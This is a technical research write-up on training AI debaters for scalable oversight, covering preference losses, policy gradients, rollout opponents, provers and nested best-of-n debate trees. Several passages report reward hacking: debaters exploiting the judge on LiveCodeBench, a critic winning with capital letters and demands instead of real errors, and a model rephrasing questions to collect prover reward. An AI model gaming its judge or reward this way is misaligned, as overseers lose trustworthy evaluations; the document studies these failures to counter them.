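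NVIDIA's researchers developed almost the same loss at the same time and called it reward-aware preference optimisation. They minimise a KL divergence where Arnesen and colleagues minimise a cross-entropy, but the two differ only by a term that does not depend on the model, so they produce the same updates. *Reward-aware Preference Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows how the method relates to DPO and a variant called cDPO. Ordinary DPO is the limiting case in which every difference in reward is infinite. cDPO gives the better speech in every pair the same soft target, such as 0.8, however large the difference in reward.

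#### The supervised term

Both losses described so far depend only on the gap between two speeches, and a gap can widen while both speeches become less likely. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a widely used training library, notes that DPO typically lowers the probability of the rejected answer rather than raising that of the preferred one. The lost probability goes to other speeches that nobody has scored.

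To counter this, Arnesen and colleagues add a small supervised term that encourages the model to produce the better speech in each pair, a_w. They write this term as α π(a_w), with α = 0.005. Taken literally, the formula would instead lower the probability of the better speech, because training minimises the loss. The effect would also be negligible, because a speech of 250 tokens (words or parts of words) with an average log-probability of −1 has a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁰⁹.

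The usual supervised loss is the negative log-probability, so the intended term is presumably −α log π(a_w | h). It is still unclear whether the log-probability is summed or averaged over the tokens. For the 250-token speech, the sum would add 1.25 to the loss, more than the preference term typically contributes, while the average would add 0.005. Anyone reproducing the method would need to check the released code before reusing the value of α.

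#### Two iterations of training

In an earlier write-up, the group reported that untrained open models argued in generalities, ran out of space before reaching their main point, and opened with phrases like "Good morning, judge". Arnesen and colleagues therefore first trained Llama 3 to imitate 2,574 speeches from debates by people and by GPT-4-Turbo. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, produced the starting model for everything that follows.

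They then ran two iterations of the modified DPO. In each, the current model produced 7,512 pairs through branching rollouts. The second iteration pooled the new pairs with the old ones, 15,024 in all, and retrained the starting model on the shuffled set instead of continuing from the first iteration's model. This guards against forgetting what the model learned from the earlier pairs, but half of the scores in the pool come from debates between two copies of the starting model, which the trained debater has since surpassed.

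The paper describes the learning rate for the second iteration as lower than the first iteration's 10⁻⁵ but gives it as 5⁻⁵. Both that value and the likely intended one, 5 × 10⁻⁵, are higher than 10⁻⁵.

### Four ways to turn confidence into a reward

The target preference above uses the judge's confidence directly. Arnesen and colleagues compared this with three alternatives:

- **Probability:** the reward is γC, and the target is σ(γ[C₀ − C₁]).
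- **Log-probability:** the reward is γ log C, and the target is C₀^γ / (C₀^γ + C₁^γ).
- **Logit:** the reward is γ log[C/(1 − C)], the logarithm of the odds. With γ = 1, the target is C₀(1 − C₁) / [C₀(1 − C₁) + C₁(1 − C₀)].
- **Binary:** the target is 1 for the speech with the higher confidence, which is ordinary DPO.

The logit formula can be read as a conditional probability. Suppose each speech independently wins with probability equal to the judge's confidence for that speech. The target is then the probability that a₀ wins, given that exactly one of them wins.

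If the scores are exact, all four rewards rank siblings the same way. They differ in how much weight they give to a difference in score, and how much they differ depends on where the two scores fall in the range. The table below compares three pairs whose scores each differ by 0.10. The probability reward uses γ = 7. The log-probability and logit rewards use about 3.5 and 1.7, chosen so that all three soft rewards give the same result on the first pair.

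| Scores | Probability | Log-probability | Logit | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.15 and 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1 |

The log-probability reward puts most weight on differences between two losing speeches, because it depends on the ratio of their scores, and a score of 0.15 is three times a score of 0.05. The logit reward puts more weight on differences near either end of the scale, so it also strongly rewards a debater for turning a near-certain win into a certain one.

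The paper's example of the logit reward does not fit its formula. The example gives scores of 0.9 and 0.1 the same target as scores of 0.99 and 0.9. But the odds for 0.9 (9 to 1) are 81 times the odds for 0.1 (1 to 9), while the odds for 0.99 (99 to 1) are only 11 times the odds for 0.9. With γ = 1, the formula therefore gives a target of 0.988 for the first pair and 0.917 for the second. Scores of 0.9 and 0.45 would have the same target as the second pair, because their odds also differ by a factor of 11.

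To choose between the rewards, Arnesen and colleagues trained one model with each for a single iteration and had the models debate each other. They set γ separately for the three soft rewards so that the preferred speeches received the same total weight across the training set. The two alternatives to the probability reward won the following shares of their debates:

| Reward | Against the starting model | Against ordinary DPO | Against the probability reward |
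|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | 79% | 67% | 41% |
| Logit | 76% | 71% | 42% |

The probability reward won 59% and 58% of its debates against the other two soft rewards, and Arnesen and colleagues adopted it. With only one training run for each reward, a lead this narrow could be partly luck. The advantage over ordinary DPO is more reliable because it is larger and all three soft rewards share it. The probability reward's success also fits the theory, since it is the only one of the four whose expected value is the judge's final confidence, which the debater is supposed to maximise.

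The comparison doesn't fully explain why ordinary DPO did worse. Binary labels ignore the size of each difference, but they also set a more extreme target for every pair. The experimenters matched the total weight only among the soft rewards, so ordinary DPO might have done worse just because its targets were too extreme. Running cDPO with a fixed soft target, chosen to match the total weight, would distinguish between the two explanations.

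### Policy gradients with siblings

DPO learns from a stored set of pairs. Policy-gradient methods generate new speeches after every small update and learn from each batch once. In their simplest form, they change the model in the direction

(R − b) ∇ log π(a | h)

where R is the reward for speech a and the gradient ∇ log π(a | h) is the change in the model that makes the speech more likely. The *baseline* b is a number to compare the reward with. A speech that beats the baseline becomes more likely, and a speech that falls short becomes less likely. The baseline may depend on the history but not on the speech itself, and a good one removes noise without changing the average direction of the updates.

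When a speech has siblings, an obvious baseline is their average reward. For the two footbridge openings, subtracting this baseline gives 0.66 − 0.48 = +0.18 and 0.48 − 0.66 = −0.18. The resulting update is close to the first step of the modified DPO, which is also roughly proportional to the difference in reward when that difference is small. Sun and colleagues show that, for any number of siblings sampled from the current model, a squared-error version of the reward-aware loss has exactly the same gradient as the leave-one-out policy gradient, which is the method just described with the KL penalty counted as part of the reward. Choosing between preference losses and policy gradients is therefore mainly a matter of how to collect the data and how long to keep it.

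In Google DeepMind's 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues train the debater with policy gradients. Their scheme, called *prefix-then-diverge*, picks one speech position per debate uniformly at random and samples siblings for that speech. The current model writes the earlier speeches once, then continues the debate once from each sibling to a verdict. Only the chosen speech contributes to the update.

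Each sibling's reward is thus an estimate of its speech value from a single rollout. In the three-speech format (solution, critique, rebuttal), the number of speeches to generate depends on which speech is being compared. With eight siblings, a number chosen here for illustration, comparing solutions takes 24 speeches, because each solution needs its own critique and rebuttal. Comparing critiques takes 17 and comparing rebuttals takes 10. All three cases need eight verdicts.

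Choosing the position uniformly also splits the updates evenly among the speeches. In the two-speech format, half of the updates train solutions and half train critiques. In the three-speech format, only a third train solutions, although the solution is the part a user would see. One model plays both roles under different prompts, so all these updates change the same weights. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its single-player value to keep training stable.

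Their reward depends on both the judge's verdict and penalties. A critique or rebuttal that exceeds its word limit loses reward in proportion to the excess, and a response without a valid section for private reasoning gets −1 whatever the judge decides. The siblings' scores therefore estimate the expected total of the verdict and any penalties. The reinforcement-learning algorithm is proprietary, so exactly how the rewards change the model is not public.

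### Comparing whole debates

A simpler policy-gradient scheme avoids branching. It runs eight complete debates on the same question and compares each debater's reward with the mean reward for that role, proposer or critic, across the eight debates. Every speech by a debater then receives that debater's result for the whole debate. The scheme is easy to add to existing training software, and every speech contributes to an update rather than serving only as context.

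For the proposals, this compares siblings, because all eight respond to the same question and nothing else. The critics, however, respond to eight different proposals. Suppose five of the proposals are correct and three are wrong, and the critics are all equally skilled, each receiving a reward of 0.2 against a correct proposal and 0.8 against a wrong one. Subtracting the mean of 0.425 gives +0.375 to each of the three critics who faced a wrong proposal and −0.225 to each of the other five, though all eight argued equally well. With prefix-then-diverge, eight equally good critiques of the same proposal would all get zero.

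This adds noise but does not teach critics the wrong goal. The quality of the proposal is settled before the critic speaks, so over many debates with the same history, good and bad luck average out for any given critique, leaving its real effect on the verdict. Including a critic's own reward in the mean shrinks the average update by an eighth but does not change its direction. Still, when proposals differ widely in quality, most of the variation in the critics' rewards may be unrelated to the critiques, and learning to criticise will take more debates.

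Rebuttals have the same problem because each responds to a different exchange. They also share one reward with the opening proposal, so the credit problem returns. The scheme is therefore best suited to short debates in which only the proposal matters.

### The imbalance of full trees

Branching at every turn gives each speech a direct competitor, but the number of branches doubles each time. With T turns, a full tree has 2^T transcripts and 2^T − 1 pairs, and the pairs are unevenly spread over the debate:

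| Turns | Transcripts to judge | Pairs in total | Pairs from the first turn | Pairs from the last turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 1 | 16 |
| 8 | 256 | 255 | 1 | 128 |

Whatever the length of the debate, slightly more than half of the pairs come from the last turn. In a five-turn debate, sixteen of the 31 pairs compare closing speeches and only one compares openings. A debater trained on all pairs equally would get far more practice at closing a debate than at opening one. The scores for closing speeches are also less precise, because each comes from a single transcript, while each opening's score averages sixteen.

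Sampling one turn at random, as Kenton and colleagues do, removes the imbalance. It also needs fewer verdicts, but the reduction in speeches is smaller. In a five-turn simultaneous debate, one pair takes between 11 and 19 speeches, depending on the turn, if the siblings share the opponent's speech in that turn. Five pairs, one from each turn, take 75 speeches and ten verdicts. A full tree takes 93 speeches and 32 verdicts, and yields all 31 pairs.

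At this length, the tree's main problem is not the number of speeches but that later turns produce more pairs and so count more in training. Giving each pair from turn t a weight of 1/2^(t − 1) fixes this by making every turn count equally. The extra pairs are still less useful than the same number of independent pairs, because they all concern one question and many share the same early speeches. Five separate debates on five questions would give more varied data. For longer debates, a full tree is impractical because it takes too many speeches, with eight turns requiring 765.

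Arnesen and colleagues hardly face this problem because their debates have only two turns. Two thirds of their pairs come from the second turn, and they don't report reweighting the pairs.

### REFUEL, a close relative

*Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes REFUEL, a method for training chatbots that combines sibling pairs with a random choice of turn. It addresses conversations in which the quality of a reply depends on what happens several turns later, as when the chatbot asks a question to clarify what the user wants. A reward model scores the whole conversation at the end, much as a judge scores a finished debate.

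In each iteration, the current model talks with a simulated user up to a randomly chosen turn. It then gives two different replies to the same message, and each conversation continues separately to its end. The difference between the two final rewards, R₀ − R₁, is an unbiased estimate of the difference between the replies' values. REFUEL changes the model so that its probabilities reflect this difference, by minimising

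( (1/η) [log(π(a₀ | h)/π_t(a₀ | h)) − log(π(a₁ | h)/π_t(a₁ | h))] − (R₀ − R₁) )²

where π_t is the model at the start of the iteration and η sets the size of the step. The bracket contains the same comparison of log-probabilities as DPO, and η plays the part of γ/β in the debate method. Like DPO, REFUEL needs no separate network to predict values, because whatever the two replies have in common cancels.

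#### Squared error and cross-entropy

The main mathematical difference between the two methods is how they handle noisy scores. A squared error is smallest at the average of the observed differences, so over many rollouts REFUEL learns the true difference in value. The modified DPO passes each difference through the sigmoid and then learns the average of the results. Because the sigmoid flattens out, large differences count for less than their full size.

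This can matter, as shown by the two speeches used earlier to separate expected confidence from the chance of winning. The steady one always ends at 0.55, and the riskier one ends at 0.45 three times in four and at 1.0 otherwise. With one rollout per speech, the observed difference (riskier minus steady) is −0.10 three times in four and +0.45 otherwise. REFUEL's target averages +0.04, which favours the riskier speech. With γ = 7, the modified DPO's target averages 0.49, which very slightly favours the steady one. Ordinary DPO's target for the riskier speech averages 0.25, which clearly favours the steady one.

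The modified loss therefore optimises something between expected confidence and the chance of winning a direct comparison. This bias away from expected confidence disappears as the scores become exact, and it is small when differences are small or the noise is symmetrical. It could still matter for speeches that rarely succeed but win completely when they do. Designers who want to maximise expected confidence have a reason to prefer the squared error, while those who care about winning might accept the bias.

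#### Fresh histories

REFUEL also differs from the debate method in the histories it trains on. It discards old data after each iteration and compares each new model with the one before it. Gao and colleagues argue that training on conversations written by another model leads to *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in a model's training data and those that arise in use.

They tested this with an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in conversations of up to five turns with a larger Llama model as the user. GPT-4 compared the results with those of the untrained model on 500 test prompts. The figures below show how often each trained model won at three points in the conversation, and the average over all five turns:

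| Training method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFUEL, after two iterations | 55.2% | 58.8% | 58.6% | 56.6% |
| Same look-ahead, but histories from a fixed dataset | 58.3% | 53.8% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Fresh histories, but training on the last turn only | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% | 54.2% |

Both alternatives use REBEL, the single-turn method REFUEL is derived from, so comparing REFUEL with them isolates the two ingredients fairly well. Each ingredient seems to add about two points. But with 500 prompts, a single win rate has a standard error of about two points, so the averages and the pattern over turns are more informative than any single win rate. REFUEL does no better than the alternatives at the first turn. Its advantage appears later in the conversation, after the model's own earlier replies have shaped the history.

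A second experiment gave a much larger effect on one of its two datasets. Gao and colleagues fixed the user's questions in advance, so that they no longer depended on the model's replies. On the first dataset, the version with look-ahead but old histories won only 34.4% of its comparisons with the untrained model, while REFUEL won 79.6%. On the other, the win rates were 78.6% and 82.8%. How much old histories hurt evidently depends on the setting.

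This risk is milder in Arnesen and colleagues' pooled data. The older half comes from the model's previous version rather than an unrelated source, and a two-turn debate has only one opening exchange in which the histories can differ. With longer debates and more iterations, the old histories would increasingly contain arguments that neither debater still makes.

Gao and colleagues prove that one of the models REFUEL produces will perform nearly as well as any policy whose typical conversations and replies are covered by the training data. The shortfall grows in proportion to the number of turns and shrinks with more iterations and a closer fit to the observed differences. This guarantee does not automatically apply to debate, because the proof assumes that the user's behaviour stays the same throughout, and in self-play the opponent improves along with the debater.

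## Choosing who continues the debate in the rollouts

Arnesen and colleagues let the model in training write both sides of every rollout, but an older model, a stronger one, or one that needs less compute could write either side. This choice can change which of two speeches scores higher.

### One flawed speech and two opponents

In the footbridge debate, B's opening quotes the flood report without its date. Suppose the judge's final confidence in B is 0.25 if A points out that the flood came after the closure, and 0.80 if A misses this. If A finds the flaw with probability p, the value of the opening is

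Q = 0.25p + 0.80(1 − p) = 0.80 − 0.55p

The opening averages 0.745 against a weak opponent that finds the flaw in one rollout out of ten, and 0.305 against a strong opponent that finds it in nine out of ten. B could also open with a more careful case, based on old inspection reports of flood damage, which ends at 0.45 against either opponent. Rollouts with the weak opponent would train B to leave out the date, while rollouts with the strong one would train B to make the careful case. The two openings have the same average when p, the probability that the opponent finds the flaw, is about 0.64.

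Neither more rollouts nor comparing siblings corrects this, because a weak opponent inflates flawed speeches more than sound ones.

### Choices of opponent

The table extends the example to five kinds of opponent, with invented detection rates. The careful opening is worth 0.45 in every row.

| Opponent in the rollouts | Chance of finding the flaw | Value of the flawed opening |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper model | 0.10 | 0.75 |
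| Earlier version of the debater | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| Current version | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Best of four replies from the current version | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Perfect play | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The simplest choice is to use the current policy on both sides. The rollouts then match the real debates, and only one model needs to be in memory. In this example, this choice still favours the flawed opening, but self-play can correct that. As B leaves out dates more often, A earns a reward for supplying them more often, and the preference reverses once A succeeds in more than 64% of rollouts. The correction fails if the model cannot detect the flaw in either role, which is a real risk when both debaters are copies of one model.

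An earlier version of the debater gives a steadier target and can prevent cycling, in which two learners keep adapting to each other without improving overall. How outdated it is depends on the stage of training. Kenton and colleagues played each proposer against critics from slightly earlier and later in the same run. The proposer kept improving for roughly the first 40% of training and the critic for roughly the first 25%. After that, neither consistently beat older opponents, and there was no clear cycling. A slightly old opponent would therefore distort the values early in training and make little difference later.

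Freezing the opponent for the whole run is riskier. A frozen opponent and a frozen judge together form a fixed scoring function, and the debater can learn its weaknesses. In a post about their paper, Kenton and colleagues hypothesise that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent the source. Drawing opponents from several past versions would reduce the reward for a trick that works on only one of them, but it would not help against weaknesses that all the versions share.

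Using a cheaper model as the opponent cuts the cost of generating a rollout's speeches by at most about half, because the opponent writes only about half of them. The saving is worthwhile if refuting a speech takes little skill, for example when the opponent only has to find the right passage in a short document.

The experimenter can get a stronger opponent without training one by sampling n replies, carrying each through to a verdict and keeping the one that leaves the judge least confident in the speaker. If one reply finds the flaw with probability p, at least one of n independent replies finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This takes n times as much compute and also favors replies whose scores are low by chance. If four replies are equally good but the judge's scores for them scatter with a standard deviation of 0.10, the lowest score will average about 0.10 below their true value.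 This error is larger for a speech whose replies get more scattered scores, so that speech will tend to be scored lower than an equally strong one.

Full minimax assumes that both sides play perfectly from here on. When one reply and one rebuttal remain, the value is

Q*(h, a) = min over b of max over a′ of C(h, a, b, a′)

where b is the opponent's reply and a′ is the speaker's rebuttal. This is the value that matters for the theoretical argument of Irving and colleagues, which assumes optimal play. Nobody can search all possible speeches, so in practice minimax means a finite tree of samples. It also depends heavily on the judge. If some misleading reply always works and has no effective rebuttal, every sibling's value falls to near zero, and the comparison no longer favours sound speeches.

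Kenton and colleagues see some merit in a strong critic that speaks second and can adapt to the proposal, because they keep only the proposer's first response at deployment and want it to hold up against the strongest criticism available. But their critic also learned to use capital letters and to demand that the judge reject the solution, so part of its strength did not come from finding errors.

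### Provers that are neither too weak nor too strong

A similar choice arises in mathematics, where a model writes a solution step by step and a program checks the final answer. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) score each step using a second policy, the *prover*, which completes the solution from a given point. A step's score is the prover's success rate after the step minus its success rate before it. They add this score to the usual reward for a correct answer.

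"Rewarding Progress" argues that using the model in training as its own prover (the model that completes the rollouts) gains nothing on average, because the reward for the final outcome already pushes the model in the same direction. Very weak and very strong provers don't help either, because the weak ones fail from almost any step and the strong ones succeed from almost any step, so the success rate barely changes between steps.

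Their theorem gives a lower bound on how much the model improves in one idealised update. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's advantages across the model's possible steps, and shrinks if the prover and the model rank those steps very differently. A useful prover therefore distinguishes between the steps more clearly than the model's own continuations do, without ranking them too differently.

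Setlur and colleagues suggest a best-of-K prover, which samples K completions and succeeds if any of them is correct. Take two steps from which a single completion succeeds 10% and 20% of the time:

| Completions per attempt | Success after the worse step | Success after the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

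Their experiments used Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters on competition mathematics. They trained verifiers to predict the prover's advantages, then used the predictions to guide a search over solution steps. For the 2B model, a best-of-4 prover worked better than best-of-2 or best-of-32. When they used the three models as provers, the 9B prover was best for the 2B model and the 27B prover was best for the 9B model. For the 27B model, the weaker 9B prover worked better than the 27B prover.

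In reinforcement learning, adding the progress rewards improved accuracy by more than 7% over outcome rewards alone and made training about six times as sample-efficient. The 2B prover worked best for both the 2B and the 9B model, although both overtook it within a few updates. In another run, the researchers rewarded steps with a strong prover's success rate instead of the change in that rate. The model learned to just rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem from there.

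The analysis applies most directly to the speaker's side of a debate, where a stronger model recovers from more weak speeches. On the opponent's side, a stronger model refutes more speeches. The table above also covers this case if we treat its rates as the chance that an opponent finds the flaw in each of two speeches. An opponent with four attempts distinguishes the two speeches best, while one with 32 refutes both almost every time.

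Two differences limit the comparison. A program checks the prover's answers, so sampling more completions finds more correct ones. With a fallible judge, sampling more replies also finds more that are persuasive but wrong. Setlur and colleagues also credit each step only with its own progress, so the prover's values don't cancel as they would in potential-based shaping. This lets the prover influence learning, but the shaping theorem then doesn't guarantee an unchanged optimum. They keep the outcome reward in the sum partly so that the model can surpass the prover rather than just imitate it.

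They expected further gains from updating the prover during training but did not test this. *SHAPE* (2026) later took up the idea of rewarding gains in estimated value. In debate, Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiments always use the current policy to continue the rollouts, so they don't test whether the debater would learn faster with a different one.

### The speaker's own later turns

The rollouts can use one model to reply to a speech and another to follow it up. A weak opponent makes the rollouts overestimate the value of flawed speeches, and a weak follow-up model makes them underestimate the value of speeches that need skilled support.

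Suppose A can open the footbridge debate in two ways. The first opening quotes only the engineer's finding, and the judge's final confidence is 0.60 however A continues. The second stresses that the council closed the bridge on 9 March. It leads to a final confidence of 0.85 if A's rebuttal contrasts this date with the date of the flood, and 0.35 if it doesn't. If the rebuttal draws this contrast in 20% of rollouts, the second opening is worth 0.45, less than the first. If it does so in 80% of rollouts, the second opening is worth 0.75. The second opening scores higher than the first only when the rebuttal draws the contrast in more than 50% of rollouts.

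This kind of undervaluation can perpetuate itself, because training makes the dated opening rarer and the debater then gets less practice at the rebuttal that would make it succeed. Having a much stronger model continue the debate causes the opposite problem, because it rewards openings that the debater cannot yet defend. The theory of Setlur and colleagues suggests a continuation of intermediate strength, such as the best of a few from the debater itself. The debater already produces such speeches some of the time, so training can soon make them more common.

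If only one side is strengthened, the same rollouts can no longer be used for both debaters. If A's rollouts pair the current A with a strengthened B, then B needs separate rollouts that pair the current B with a strengthened A.

### Rollouts with a simulated user

The other participant in a rollout can be a user rather than an opponent. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant by simulating how a conversation might continue after each of its replies. GPT-4o-mini played a user pursuing a goal over several turns. The reward was the average score of the simulated conversations. The score combined success at the task, a language model's rating of how well the assistant engaged the user, and a penalty for length.

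The assistant was a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters. The table compares two versions of it. One is the model before training, prompted to ask clarifying questions, and the other is the version that Wu and colleagues updated with DPO while it took part in the simulations.

| Task | Measure | Prompted model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing documents | Overlap with a target article (BLEU score) | 35.0 | 36.8 |
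| Writing code | Share of programs that pass the tests | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Solving mathematics problems | Share of correct answers | 12.5% | 16.5% |

These results come from conversations with the same kind of simulated user as in training, so they could partly reflect adaptation to its habits. Wu and colleagues therefore asked 201 people to write documents with one of several anonymous assistants. The trained assistant raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%, which suggests that training with a cheap simulated partner can carry over to real people.

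That is encouraging for rollouts that use little compute, but debate is harder. A user wants the conversation to succeed, so even an imperfect simulation of the user can reward helpful questions. A debater, however, benefits directly from whatever its simulated opponent fails to notice.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses words. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely next word, so every rollout from the same speech is essentially the same. Suppose the current opponent finds the missing date 40% of the time, but its most likely reply misses it. The opening then always scores 0.80 at temperature zero, although its average over ordinary samples is 0.58. Temperature-zero scores measure one continuation rather than the expected value, even though they look reliable because they never vary.

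If the aim is to estimate how the current debaters would finish, the rollouts should use the same temperature as the real debates. A very high temperature makes both debaters more error-prone, which changes their strength just as switching models would. Sibling speeches can use a different temperature because they are meant to give the debater distinct options to compare, and it learns little from two nearly identical openings, however accurately the rollouts score them.

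### Stopping before the end

Long rollouts take a lot of compute. In an eight-turn debate with simultaneous speeches, a full rollout from the end of the first turn needs 14 more speeches, while a rollout that stops after two more turns needs four. Wu and colleagues limit their simulations this way and compare windows of one, two and three turns on the document task. Longer windows generally improved performance and efficiency, and every window did better than rewarding the immediate response alone.

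The stopping point also determines who speaks last. Suppose a reply cuts the judge's confidence in a speech from 0.70 to 0.40, and a rebuttal restores it to 0.60. Stopping after the reply undervalues the speech by 0.20. It would also penalize speeches that invite an obvious objection, even when the speaker has a good answer to it. If rollouts have to be short, siblings should at least stop at the same point, preferably after both sides have had a chance to respond.

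Whether the omitted turns matter depends on the task and the judge. Kenton and colleagues found that a rebuttal gave no advantage with their standard judge, as in Elasky and colleagues' debates, but clearly helped when they prevented the judge from reasoning at length. Stopping a rollout early is most useful when the judge can assess the exchange without the missing speeches.

### A tree of 50,000 debates per question

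*Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026), by Gould, Martin and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, gives the most detailed comparison of opponents. They sampled a large tree of arguments for each question, without training the debaters, and calculated which solutions would win under different amounts of selection.

For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 model calls and cost about $500 per question. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged the finished exchanges for about $3 more. It answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the researchers used the probability of "yes", divided by the combined probability of "yes" and "no", as the proposer's chance of winning.

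They then applied *nested best-of-n*, working backwards from the verdicts. In the version without rebuttals, it has three steps:

1. For each solution, calculate how the critic would choose if it drew m critiques and kept the most damaging one.
2. Average the judge's probabilities under that choice to get the solution's score.
3. Calculate how the proposer would choose if it drew n solutions and kept the one with the highest score, and record how often that solution is correct.

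With rebuttals, the procedure first selects among the rebuttals to each critique in the proposer's favour. None of this requires new samples. If N solutions are ranked from worst to best, the chance of choosing the one at rank r is

(r/N)ⁿ − ((r − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution gets 18% of the probability, compared with 2% without selection. Varying n and m therefore simulates proposers and critics of different strengths from a single tree.

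The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (puzzles with coloured grids) and miniF2F (mathematical proofs in the formal language Lean). The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved in one to four of eight attempts, to leave room for improvement.

Selecting solutions with the judge alone improved accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI. On LiveCodeBench, accuracy fell while the proposer's win rate rose, which suggests that selection was picking solutions that fooled the judge. Adding a critic generally improved accuracy, and it reduced exploitation of the judge on LiveCodeBench and Lean. Adding a rebuttal improved results further on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI but hurt them on Lean. To check whether the extra text alone explained the gains, the team gave the proposer a larger thinking budget instead. Debate still did better on LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI,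 but extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Making the critic stronger had no detectable effect overall. Choosing the most damaging of ten critiques gave nearly the same accuracy as using ordinary critiques, and the same was true of rebuttals. These results held for other debaters and judges, and for 30 more questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet sometimes solved. A small benefit is still possible, because stronger selection concentrates the calculation on fewer critiques, which makes the estimates noisier.

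The effect of critic selection also varied by question. It helped on five of the ten programming questions, where better critics calculated a concrete counterexample. On another question, even the strongest critic could not find one, and selection made the result worse.

One of the successful cases shows the limits of selection, because the strongest critique was right that the proposed formula fails but won with a wrong number. The task is to find the expected number of random moves needed to visit every point of a tree with several equal arms, starting from the centre. The formula gives 6 for two arms of length one. A weak critique also gave 6 and supported the formula, which left the judge at 0.59 in the proposer's favour. The strongest critique gave 4 as the correct value, and the judge's probability fell to zero. The correct value is 5, because reaching the first end takes one move and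 reaching the other takes four more on average.

### Averaging critiques or selecting the harshest

The comparison between ordinary and optimised critics leaves out the effect of averaging over critiques. Even without selection, a solution's score in the tree is the average over all 50 critiques, so the "ordinary critic" condition already gives a precise estimate of the solution's value against an ordinary opponent.

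A follow-up comment under the Arcadia Alignment post separates the effects of two ways to use extra critiques. Averaging the judge's scores over them, which makes the estimate more precise, had a large effect. Selecting the critique that damages the solution most had very little effect, except on LiveCodeBench with both critiques and rebuttals.

This surprised the commenter, because recent work had found that simple majority voting matches more elaborate ways of combining models' answers, but here debate did about 20 points better. *Debate or Vote*, for example, found that majority voting alone accounted for most of the gains usually credited to multi-agent debate across seven language benchmarks. The two findings need not conflict, because in that setting several models exchange answers and revise their own, and no critic tries to persuade a weaker judge.

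For dense rewards on a limited budget, the comment suggests averaging four ordinary replies to a speech to get a better estimate of Q, rather than keeping only the harshest reply. Averaging would usually have worked better on these tasks, and it also avoids the bias that comes from selecting the lowest of several noisy scores.

### Why frozen critics may have failed in training

These results seem to conflict with the conclusion Kenton and colleagues drew from preliminary training runs, that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential. In those runs, debates with frozen critics did no better than training the proposer against the judge alone, and sometimes did worse. But Kenton and colleagues describe the runs in a single sentence, without figures, so they are much weaker evidence than the main experiment, in which a co-trained critic reduced exploitation of the judge.

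The most likely explanation is the amount of optimisation. Choosing the best of ten or twenty solutions applies only mild pressure and starts over with each question. Reinforcement learning accumulates what works over thousands of questions, so a proposer can learn a style of solution that a frozen critic never challenges effectively. Gould and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect such general tricks. They also suggest that a stronger critic may start to matter only once the proposer has learned to exploit the ordinary critic.

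Averaging may also have contributed, since the tree scores each solution against 50 critiques, whereas each branch in the training scheme of Kenton and colleagues normally continues only once. Scores from a single continuation are noisier, which slows learning, so the gain from the critic could come too late if the proposer is already learning to fool the judge.

The critics may also have differed in quality. Sonnet was stronger than the judge it addressed, whereas the critics were not stronger than their judges in the two pairings where Elasky and colleagues found no benefit from debate. This explanation is hard to assess because Kenton and colleagues don't identify their frozen critics.

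If accumulated optimisation is the main reason, freezing the rollout opponent for a few updates should do little harm, while freezing it for a whole run would make exploitation more likely. One could test this in training by varying only how often the opponent is refreshed, keeping the number of critiques per solution fixed.

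## How many rollouts to sample, and what can replace them

The choice of opponent determines what a rollout measures. Sampling more rollouts makes the estimate more precise but takes more compute, because each rollout from an early speech requires generating several more speeches and a verdict. The precision that training needs depends on where the noise comes from and how many questions the labels cover.

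### Noise from continuations and noise from verdicts

Suppose A has just opened the footbridge debate, and the trainer wants to know the value Q of that opening. Two rollouts can end differently because the debaters say different things. Two verdicts on the same transcript can also differ, because a judge that reasons before answering may reason differently each time. The j-th verdict on the i-th rollout can be written as

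C_ij = Q + u_i + e_ij

Here u_i is the luck of the i-th continuation, with variance σ_c², and e_ij is the judge's inconsistency on that transcript, with variance σ_v². Both average zero. If the trainer samples n rollouts and collects m verdicts, or votes, on each, the average contains n independent values of u and nm independent values of e. Its variance is therefore

σ_c²/n + σ_v²/(nm)

Another vote on an existing transcript reduces only the judge's part of this variance, while another rollout reduces both parts. For a fixed total number of votes, it is always best to put each vote on a new transcript. Repeated votes make sense only because a vote usually costs less than a new continuation. If a continuation costs g and a vote costs v, a budget B pays for B/(g + mv) rollouts, and the variance becomes (σ_c² + σ_v²/m)(g + mv)/B. This is smallest at

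m = (σ_v/σ_c) √(g/v)

Extra votes are therefore a good buy when the judge is erratic or the rest of the debate is long.

In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues average eight yes-or-no votes on a single rollout. Suppose that the true value is 0.5, so one vote on one rollout has a variance of 0.25. If, for illustration, the continuations account for 0.04 of this variance, the judge accounts for the other 0.21.

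| Rollouts | Votes on each | Variance from continuations | Variance from votes | Standard deviation of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.040 | 0.210 | 0.50 |
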